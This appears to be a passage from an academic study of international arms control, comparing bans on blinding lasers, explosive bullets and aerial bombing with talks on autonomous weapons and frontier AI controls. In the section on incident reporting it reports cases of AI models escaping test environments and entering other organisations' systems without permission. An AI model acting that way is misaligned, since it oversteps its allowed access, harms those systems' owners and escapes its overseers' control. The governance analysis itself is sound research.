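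Doswald-Beck notes that governments at first did more than the text required, since the United States cancelled a laser that was officially a weapon against optical equipment. Norinco also seems to have withdrawn its laser from sale. Three years later, however, Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) reported that the American armed forces appeared to be modifying some of the old weapons into dazzlers, which are supposed to blind only temporarily.

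The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons has 111 parties, according to the United Nations' official list, *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes*. China joined in 1998, Russia in 1999, Israel in 2000 and the United States in 2009. Of the twelve governments that opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in 2025, all but North and South Korea are parties to the protocol. A general dislike of binding weapons law therefore cannot explain why the other ten oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons.

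The support condition shows why such a weak ban could still attract great powers. Autonomous weapons were worth 10 to a great power in the earlier example, but suppose a blinding laser is worth only 0.5, rivals' lasers do harm of 2, and the state values the norm at 0.5. Even if the ban removes just a tenth of the harm, p × h + r is 0.7, which exceeds the laser's value, so the state supports the ban. When a government places so little value on a weapon, it hardly needs inspections before giving it up.

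The American government also changed its position in less than a year. Between January and October 1995, politicians began to pay attention to the issue, and the Pentagon reviewed whether the lasers were worth defending. The country's power, its rivals and the law of war did not change in that time.

### Principles and summits

All CCW parties accepted the GGE's eleven guiding principles in November 2019, because nearly every camp got something from them. Supporters of new rules could point to the principle that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. The United States got a principle about technology helping armed forces comply with IHL. Russia could cite the one describing the CCW as the appropriate forum. Other principles deal with hacking, theft by terrorists and the danger of describing machines as if they were people.

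*Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) records that Germany called the principles a "politically binding regulation", while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots tended to think them redundant. The campaign was closer to the truth, since no state is known to have given up a weapon or changed its doctrine because of them. Governments do use the principles in argument, however, and both supporters of a treaty and the United States rely on the point that responsibility stays with people.

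The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and about 58 states had endorsed it by late 2024. Endorsing states promise to review the legality of military AI, put senior officials in charge of its riskiest uses, test it throughout its life and be able to switch it off if it behaves unexpectedly. They include Israel, Japan and South Korea, which oppose a binding treaty, and Austria and New Zealand, which want one. Russia, China and India did not endorse the declaration.

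Much of the declaration resembles what the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already required, so it required few concessions from Washington. Creutz sees the declaration as a sign that the United States was reluctant to accept anything binding. The first version committed states to human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage in November 2023, perhaps because most of the countries it wanted to sign had no such weapons.

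The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM.

| Summit | Endorsed the final text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | No | No |

Russia was not invited to the first summit because of its invasion of Ukraine. None of the texts was binding, and none required a state to give up a weapon. The 2026 version asked governments to keep people responsible for AI-enabled weapons, maintain clear chains of command and share information about oversight where national security allowed.

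Creutz argues that states seeking stricter rules would make more progress with the great powers through voluntary texts than through treaties. The record of the summits supports this only for the early years. In 2026 the United States refused commitments much like those it had promoted in 2023, although keeping them would have been no harder than before. The change of administration is the most likely reason, as it is for the American votes at the UN since 2025. Undemanding commitments make agreement possible, but a government that sees no benefit in them can still refuse.

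### Human decisions on nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had made no equivalent pledge by then.

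The two commitments differ. Suppose a president orders a launch after an AI system analysing satellite data warns of incoming enemy missiles. This satisfies the Lima statement because a person made the decision. It may break the 2022 promise, because the warning was critical to informing that decision and a machine may have produced it without a human check. The Lima statement also has no definitions or inspections, and both promises cover activity inside secret command systems.

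No state is known to have given up a weapon because of these statements. Leaders had little reason to want machines that could start a nuclear war without them. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were approaching, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A computer that launched on such a warning would have brought retaliation on the country that built it. A state has a stronger reason to automate if it fears that an attack could kill its leaders before they respond, which is why the Soviet Union built Perimeter. Accounts differ on how much Perimeter leaves to its duty officers.

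China's conduct in 2024 is a partial test of whether a government's status affects which limits it accepts. In September it declined to endorse the Seoul summit's text, which included a call for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later, in Lima, it accepted a similar commitment in a statement by the Chinese and US presidents. China may prefer commitments it makes as an equal of the United States to those drafted by a large group. But the Lima wording was narrower and came without the rest of the Seoul text, so China may have accepted it because it was a smaller commitment.

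### Explosive bullets and bombing from the air

Researchers have compared the laser ban with two older attempts to control weapons before armies had used them widely. The first concerned bullets that exploded inside the body. Russia offered to renounce them if others did, and in 1868 nineteen states signed the St Petersburg Declaration, which bans explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams and so let armies keep their artillery shells. Britain insisted that the ban apply only in wars between signatories, which left it free to use the bullets in colonial wars.

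In the 1890s Britain began making "dum-dum" bullets, which expand in the body. Its rivals proposed a ban at the Hague peace conference of 1899, and British commentators complained that the rivals wanted to take away a useful British weapon. Britain resisted, but accepted the ban in 1907 because it had come to care more about its reputation than about the bullets' military advantage, although some of its officers still wanted them.

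A ban on bombing from the air did not last. In 1899 governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons, which were too inaccurate to be of much use. They set the ban to expire after five years because they expected better airships by then. In 1907 a conference failed to secure a general renewal.

| Government | Ban of 1899 | Renewal in 1907 | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Refused to ratify | Supported | Feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy |
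| France, Germany, Italy | Ratified | Opposed | Had moved ahead in aeronautics |

All four governments switched sides within eight years, and in the direction we would expect if military advantage determined their positions. This is better evidence for that explanation than most of the record on autonomous weapons, where governments have rarely changed position on a treaty.

Italy dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in 1911, and by 1918 all the main belligerents had bombed cities. Lawyers drafted rules on air warfare in 1923, but no government adopted them. At the disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934 the United States proposed abolishing bombers, but other delegations worried that civil aircraft could replace them. Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons raise a similar concern about ordinary drones.

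The researchers conclude that early bans work best when governments expect little military benefit from a weapon and see serious moral objections to it. A state that expects a large benefit may still support a ban to hold back a rival, as Britain did in 1907. When a weapon has never been used and so has no victims, opponents of a ban can easily argue that nobody has proved it inhumane. The American delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, made this argument against a ban on gas shells at the 1899 conference. Campaigners against blinding lasers answered it by pointing to the injuries caused by an older weapon. A 1994 ICRC brochure showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

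The researchers also argue that failed rules can be useful later. The League of Nations invoked the 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China in the 1930s, and states agreed on binding rules for air attacks on land targets in Additional Protocol I in 1977, after bombing had killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. The argument is fair but hard to test. Anyone who expects a failed rule to succeed eventually can always say it needs more time, and three cases cannot show whether the law of 1977 would have been different without the earlier attempts.

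### What the successful limits have in common

Governments agreed to the binding bans and the nuclear statements under similar conditions. They expected little benefit from the weapon or practice, had substitutes such as ordinary bullets and human officers, and could comply without scrapping equipment they relied on. They also had reason to fear being harmed themselves, because a rival could copy the weapon or a machine's mistake could start a war. Aerial bombing helps show which of these conditions matter most.

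| Case | Low expected value | Good substitutes | Little to scrap | Harm could return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ban |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ban |
| Machines deciding on nuclear use, 2022–24 | Yes, for most | Yes | Yes | Yes | Statements |
| Bombing from the air, 1907 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Ban lapsed |
| Bombers, 1932–34 | No | No | No | Yes | No agreement |

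The ban on bombing from the air failed in 1907 even though no country had an air force to give up. Fear of retaliation did not produce a ban in the 1930s either, although many European capitals were within reach of foreign bombers. The failed limits differ more clearly from the successful ones in that governments expected the weapons to be valuable and had no good substitutes for them. This is only suggestive with so few cases, and I expect the two conditions to be hard to separate, since a weapon with good substitutes is less valuable.

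Sauer applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. Blinding lasers were a niche capability, and armies could partly replace landmines and cluster munitions with other weapons. Nothing else combines autonomy's advantages in speed, manpower and resistance to jamming. Sauer still thinks great powers should want limits in their own interest, because machines reacting to each other at high speed could escalate a crisis before anyone could stop them. The history of bombing suggests that this shared danger may not be enough to make governments agree on limits.

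The laser ban was also easier to write because lasers cause a characteristic injury. Rosert and Sauer point out that lasers blind people and mines cause lost limbs, whereas a person killed by an autonomous weapon may have the same wounds as a person killed by a piloted one. They suggest requiring human control over attacks instead of banning a category of weapon. That would avoid the problem of definition, but it would apply to many weapons that armed forces value, so governments would probably have to give up more than they did under the laser ban.

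Parts of the dispute are closer to the conditions of 1995. Few commanders want a weapon that behaves unpredictably, yet the GGE left the proposed ban on such weapons out of its final text. Governments may have feared that others would interpret "unpredictable" to include weapons they do want, such as any system that uses machine learning. In 1995 the United States could settle a similar worry by writing the definition itself.

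## What the explanations predict for controls on frontier AI

Governments gave up blinding lasers partly because they expected little from them, but they expect a great deal from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by President Trump that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A government with that aim would probably be as reluctant to limit its AI models as it is to limit its drones. But unlike most weapons, a badly controlled model could also do serious damage in the country that built it.

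### Five rules governments could agree on

A control norm is a shared rule, binding or not, that keeps AI systems under human direction or limits how people build and use them. Most of the norms that governments and campaigners have proposed fall into five kinds, and a leading state would have to give up much more under some than under others.

Human authority over high-stakes actions means a person must decide on things like a missile strike or cutting off a city's electricity. The drawbacks are small if the list of actions is short, but much larger if it includes defences that have to work in seconds, such as blocking a cyberattack.

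A shutdown rule would require developers to be able to stop a model. Switching off one building is not enough, so the developer has to know where every copy is running and cancel the passwords the model has received. Customers also need a way to carry on without the model. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall downloaded copies.

Incident reporting would require a company or government to tell others when a model escapes its operators' control. Anthropic has already reported four such cases, in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents during tests. A useful rule would have to specify how serious an incident must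 be to require a report, whom to tell and how quickly.

A training limit would cap the computation that developers may use to train a model, or pause large training runs. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is one of the most ambitious proposals. It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people.

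Inspecting computing centres would let outsiders check what the chips are doing. This would mainly help enforce a training limit, and it would expose commercial and military secrets.

### How frontier AI differs from autonomous weapons

Dozens of countries can build an attack drone, but a few companies in the United States and China make nearly all of the most capable AI models. An agreement between those two governments could cover most frontier AI without the other 126 parties to the CCW. Other states would have little to give up, so the support condition implies that most of them would favour limits, as most states without advanced drones do, but they would have little influence over the result. The agreement would soon become insufficient if companies kept publishing the weights of models only slightly less capable than the best.

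Frontier AI models are also civilian products. An army can give up a laser without affecting anyone else, but a training limit would delay systems that companies want to sell to hospitals, banks and software firms. The gain that a state gives up (*a* in the support condition) therefore includes income from these sales as well as any military advantage. Germany and France could narrow a ban on autonomous weapons to spare their exports, but a training limit is harder to narrow because the same model may write software for a bank and plan operations for an army.

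Finally, the developer of a frontier model bears part of the risk. The victims of a Harpy that strikes the wrong radar usually live in another country, whereas a model that escapes from a test may first damage the developer's own computers or companies and hospitals at home. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in its leaked share prospectus and also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which arms manufacturers do not normally do about their products.

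### What each explanation implies

If military power decides positions, states without frontier AI should support all five rules, and the leading states should accept only those that leave their lead intact. Shutdown rules would restrict the leading states little, because a commander or company usually wants to be able to stop a system anyway, but a training limit would take away their advantage.

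If national status shapes governments' positions, they should care more about who writes the rules than about what the rules contain. The United States and China would then accept limits from each other that they would refuse from a UN majority. Russia would be the best test because it has no frontier model. If it cares mainly about power, it should want limits on the two leaders, but if it cares more about status, it should resist any arrangement they drafted without it.

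A state that feels threatened will probably object to requiring human approval where a machine must act in seconds, and resist limits on AI training more as tension rises. But it has good reason to want a hotline with its rival. If a Chinese model escaped from a laboratory and broke into American hospitals' computer systems, the United States might mistake this for a Chinese attack, and a prompt warning from Beijing could prevent retaliation.

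Industry influence did not explain governments' positions on autonomous weapons, but it may matter more for frontier AI because the companies are larger and governments depend on them for expertise. Companies would probably accept rules they already follow and resist limits and inspections, and their governments would probably repeat their objections. Military culture helps predict only positions on human authority and shutdown. Armed forces that supervise automatic guns would probably accept a requirement that a person be able to stop an AI system, but reject a requirement that a person approve each action.

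Legal and humanitarian traditions suggest that Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand would seek binding rules on frontier AI, while the United States would prefer voluntary ones. But the campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers relied on people those weapons had injured, and few people can yet say that an uncontrolled model injured them. A change of political leadership should quickly change whether a government signs texts that require little of it, as it did with American votes on autonomous weapons, but not whether it accepts a limit on training.

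| Explanation | Human authority | Shutdown | Incident reports | Training limit | Inspection | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military power | Leaders accept a short list | Leaders accept | Leaders accept vague terms | Leaders resist, others support | Leaders resist unless it secures a limit on a rival | The leading state accepts a limit it cannot check |
| National status | Accepted between equals | Accepted between equals | Accepted between equals | Possible only between equals | Only if mutual | Washington or Beijing accepts from a UN majority what it refused in private talks |
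| Threats | Resisted where seconds matter | Accepted | Welcomed | Resisted more as tension rises | Resisted more as tension rises | A crisis over Taiwan makes both governments readier to accept limits |
| AI industry | Accepted | Accepted, except by publishers of weights | Detailed rules resisted | Resisted | Resisted | A government refuses limits that its leading firms ask for, or imposes limits they oppose |
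| Military culture | Supervision accepted, approval of each action resisted | Accepted | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Forces with automatic guns insist on approving each action |
| Legal and humanitarian tradition | Sponsors of earlier bans want a treaty | Same | Same | Same | Same | Those sponsors are no more active on AI than other small states |
| Political leadership | Changes with the government | Changes with the government | Changes with the government | Stays the same | Stays the same | A new president with the same lead and rivals signs a training limit |

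Some of the refuting observations would be stronger evidence than others. A crisis over Taiwan could frighten both governments into an agreement even if each still wanted better models, and a new president might accept a limit because of new evidence of danger.

Capacity, military need and political leadership did best on autonomous weapons. Together they suggest the following forecast for each rule.

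| Rule | Who would resist | Form in which it could pass | What would refute the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authority | Armed forces, if it covers more than a few grave decisions | Statement by national leaders | A binding text that also covers ordinary strikes |
| Shutdown | Companies that publish weights | Company standards or national law, perhaps a voluntary declaration | A leading government will not ask it even of its own companies |
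| Incident reports | Developers and intelligence agencies, because reports reveal weaknesses | Private channel between two governments | Washington and Beijing publish thresholds and deadlines, and keep to them during a dispute |
| Training limit | The leading state and its companies, and the state behind if a limit would keep it there | Treaty between the leading states, with inspection | Both keep to a voluntary limit for a year without inspection |
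| Inspection | Both leading states | Only as part of a training limit | One of them admits foreign inspectors and receives no limit in return |

### A training limit between two leading states

The support condition shows what would have to change for a training limit to pass. A state backs a limit when p × h + r is greater than a, where a is the state's gain from further training, h is the harm it would suffer from its rival's further training, p is the share of that harm the limit removes, and r is the value the state places on the norm. In another example with invented numbers, a leading state would gain 10 from further training and suffer 12 from its rival's, so it would back a limit when 12p + r is greater than 10.

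| Case for the leading state | a | h | p | r | p × h + r | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection, no danger to the builder | 10 | 12 | 0.5 | 1 | 7 | Opposes |
| No inspection, danger to the builder | 6 | 12 | 0.5 | 1 | 7 | Supports |
| Inspection, no danger to the builder | 10 | 12 | 0.8 | 1 | 10.6 | Supports |
| Inspection and danger to the builder | 6 | 12 | 0.8 | 1 | 10.6 | Supports |

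In the cases with danger, officials believe there is a 10 per cent chance that a more powerful model would escape control and cause damage of 40 at home. The expected loss is 4, so further training is worth only 6. The state then supports even a leaky limit, because it gives up less by forgoing that training.

The result depends heavily on that 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, further training is worth 8, and the state opposes a limit without inspection. Above 7.5 per cent, it supports one. Above 25 per cent, further training has a negative value, so the state should stop whether or not its rival does. A treaty without inspection therefore matters most to a government that considers the danger serious but not overwhelming. Officials who believe the winner of the race will dominate the world may put the gain at 20 instead of 10. They would then reject a limit with inspection, even after subtracting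 4 for the danger.

An uncontrolled foreign model could also do damage abroad, which raises h. If the same expected loss of 4 applies to the rival's models, the leading state's h rises to 16, and the total without inspection rises from 7 to 9.

#### Why inspection could work better than for drones

Inspectors would find it harder to miss the equipment needed to train a frontier model than the software change that lets a drone attack without approval. If a limit applied to training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and each chip carried out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a centre with 100,000 chips would pass the limit in about 29 days. It might draw 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average, which is hard to hide from satellites and grid operators. A secret site with 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years for the same run.

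A middle-sized site is a bigger problem, since 10,000 chips could do the run in about nine and a half months. The limit would also weaken with time. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, after three years the same 10,000 chips could reach that ability in about five weeks. Governments would have to lower the limit regularly, reopening the argument each time. Inspectors would also need to distinguish training from serving customers, because the same chips do both.

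Supporters of a treaty concede that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead. Both would make joining less attractive. If an inspection scheme raised p to 0.8 but reduced the leading state's payoff by 1 through exposed secrets, that state would no longer support it unless building carried some danger for the builder, because 10.6 is less than 11.

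#### The state that is behind

A treaty also needs the other state's agreement. Suppose the lagging state would gain 9 from its own further training and lose 14 from the leader's further training. Inspection helps the lagging state less because the leader keeps the models it has already trained, so p is only 0.5.

| Limit, with inspection | Expected loss at home | Leading state | State behind | Agreement |
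|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop where they are | 0 | Supports (10.6 against 10) | Opposes (8 against 9) | No |
| The state behind may catch up, then both stop | 0 | Opposes (8.2 against 10) | Supports (8 against 5) | No |
| Both stop where they are | 4 | Supports (10.6 against 6) | Supports (8 against 5) | Yes |
| The state behind may catch up, then both stop | 4 | Supports (8.2 against 6) | Supports (8 against 1) | Yes |

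Letting the trailing state catch up reduces what that state gives up from 9 to 5, but it also protects the leader less, so the leader's p falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Each design satisfies both states if there is a danger at home, but not otherwise.

China already reasons this way about nuclear weapons. It has long resisted formal talks with the United States on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

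The United States can also hold China back by restricting its access to advanced chips. If such controls cut the harm from China's models from 12 to 9, the total for a limit without inspection falls to 5.5, and the United States opposes the limit even when further training is worth only 6. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two governments were still arguing about these controls when Trump arrived in Shenzhen in November. China would presumably want relief from them as part of any training limit.

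### The White House Accord

The main American response to the incidents of 2026 was voluntary. On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Mascellino describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, including any unintended hacking. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should also assess it, and an independent board committee should oversee everything.

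The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, although the text says that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. The accord sets no limit on training, and its auditors report to the companies' boards. Foreign governments have no part in it.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that the companies accepted in December. They are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must hire auditors a month before they must have standards to audit. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitment on the board committee is even weaker, since The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task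 force sets deadline for external auditor* reports only that the companies "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January.

This fits the forecast that undemanding, voluntary rules pass first. The test is limited because the companies were dealing with their own government and many of them already had safety teams. A better test will be whether an auditor who finds a serious fault can delay a profitable model.

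The accord is also evidence against the idea that industry writes government policy on AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Basu calls the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. At least one leading company, Anthropic, wanted stricter rules than the government did, as it had in its dispute with the Pentagon. Emil Michael, who defended the Pentagon's side of that dispute, is now a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord. Companies that want looser rules may still have more influence than Anthropic, and the accord's light terms suited them.

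### Talks between the United States and China

Trump received Xi in Washington in late September 2026. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards for AI while Trump resisted curbs. Two days later the governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' statements, both included in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, but the White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange by November, while the Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and expected it in November.

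In the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit but cited experts who thought working groups could stop problems from escalating. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

On 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped to build a channel for warnings about risks and to exchange standards for testing large models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A hotline without thresholds is still useful if officials use their judgment, but a government that wanted to hide an embarrassing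 escape could claim the incident wasn't serious enough to report.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, and on 20 November Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His fuller remarks, quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), leave the agreement's scope unclear. He first spoke of "any military decisions", which would include a ship's gun choosing which missile to shoot down, but then said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which would exclude the gun and probably most drone attacks. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

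Early in the morning after the understanding, the CCW conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate on autonomous weapons, a mandate the United States had opposed. The American government had agreed with China alone on a broad principle about human involvement while refusing to negotiate rules with 127 other parties. The status explanation implies this, but the cost explanation accounts for it equally well, because the understanding had no definitions or inspectors and Trump could interpret it as he liked.

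Trump's own remarks suggest some movement. On the flight home, he told NBC News by telephone that having controls on the technology, even minimal ones, was a good thing, the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm reported. That was less than two months after the Washington summit.

Russia met the United States and China in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Takeaways from the historic summit among Trump, Xi and Putin* (Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani, 2026) describes the resulting declaration as "more symbolism than substance". It promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and it contained no arms-control commitments. Trump described AI as a subject of his talks with Xi, and the AI dialogue and incident channel are between the United States and China. If those talks produce real rules, Russia's reaction will help to show whether it cares more about the leading countries' power or about its own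 exclusion.

### The UN's dialogue and scientific panel

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies without a vote, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise research on AI's risks and benefits. The dialogue is a forum for governments to discuss policy, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect a computing centre or restrict a model. Both deal only with civilian uses, so the dispute over autonomous weapons is outside their remit.

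The panel requires very little of great powers, but the United States has still opposed it. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to exercise centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and Russia voted in favour.

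The American vote contradicts the simplest version of the power explanation, in which leading states accept anything that doesn't constrain them. The United States may have feared that advice would lead to rules later. But it accepted a dialogue with China the same year that was equally without powers, which suggests that it objected to the UN as the forum. The Trump administration has treated other UN texts in much the same way, including the 2026 resolution on small arms. China's vote is as hard to interpret as its support for a narrow ban on autonomous weapons, since endorsing a panel without powers didn't constrain it and made it look cooperative.

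| Rule | Record to early December 2026 | Agreement with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Human authority | Oral understanding between Trump and Xi, with no published definitions | Agrees |
| Shutdown | No international rule; the accord deals with monitoring | No test yet |
| Incident reports | Agreed channel between the United States and China, thresholds unpublished | Agrees |
| Training limit | None | Agrees, but absence is weak evidence |
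| Inspection | Auditors chosen by American companies, no foreign inspectors | Agrees |

These matches support the explanations less than they appear to. Almost any theory of international politics would predict that governments start with vague promises, and none of the explanations predicted when governments would make them. The most important forecast, about training limits, remains untested because neither government has formally offered such a limit.

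### Why the weapons dispute may be a poor guide

Nuclear arms control may be a better comparison for frontier AI than the CCW. During the Cold War two states held most of the dangerous technology, and each feared a disaster that would destroy its own cities. In 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to war, they set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In 1972 they capped their long-range missile launchers and used satellites to check compliance. In 1988 the Soviet Union, which had rejected foreign inspectors for decades, let Americans begin monitoring the gates of a missile factory, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. A forecaster who had studied only large disarmament conferences would probably not have predicted any of these steps.

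Frontier AI resembles that case more than it resembles drones in several ways. Two governments could strike a deal without asking Russia or India. Large training runs need buildings that satellites can see. Both countries could suffer from the same accident, and ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes analysts who describe AI as a shared risk. The Cuban crisis also suggests that danger can make rivals more willing to accept limits, contrary to what the threats explanation implies.

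Government positions on frontier AI also change faster. The United States opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons under three administrations, with few surprises. On AI controls, Trump went from resisting curbs to praising minimal ones in under two months. Positions taken in 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to those of 2028, especially if a model causes a disaster that officials can see. The weapons dispute offers no comparable case, because no accident with an autonomous weapon has threatened the country that built it on that scale. The statistical studies of that dispute also cover few cases, which makes them a weak basis for predicting how two governments will handle a different technology.

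This case is strong on who has to agree and what inspectors can check, but weaker on motive. The danger to the builder motivates controls only if leaders believe in it. Nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities before governments agreed to the first limits on them, whereas the known AI incidents have led to a voluntary accord and an unstaffed hotline, as far as the public record shows. Fear of retaliation also failed to preserve the ban on aerial bombing.

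The Cold War treaties also capped arsenals that were already large enough to destroy both sides, so neither side gave up much by accepting the caps. A training limit would come while each government still hopes that the next model will put it decisively ahead. The first limits on missiles also came nine years after the hotline, while AI companies release more capable models every few months.
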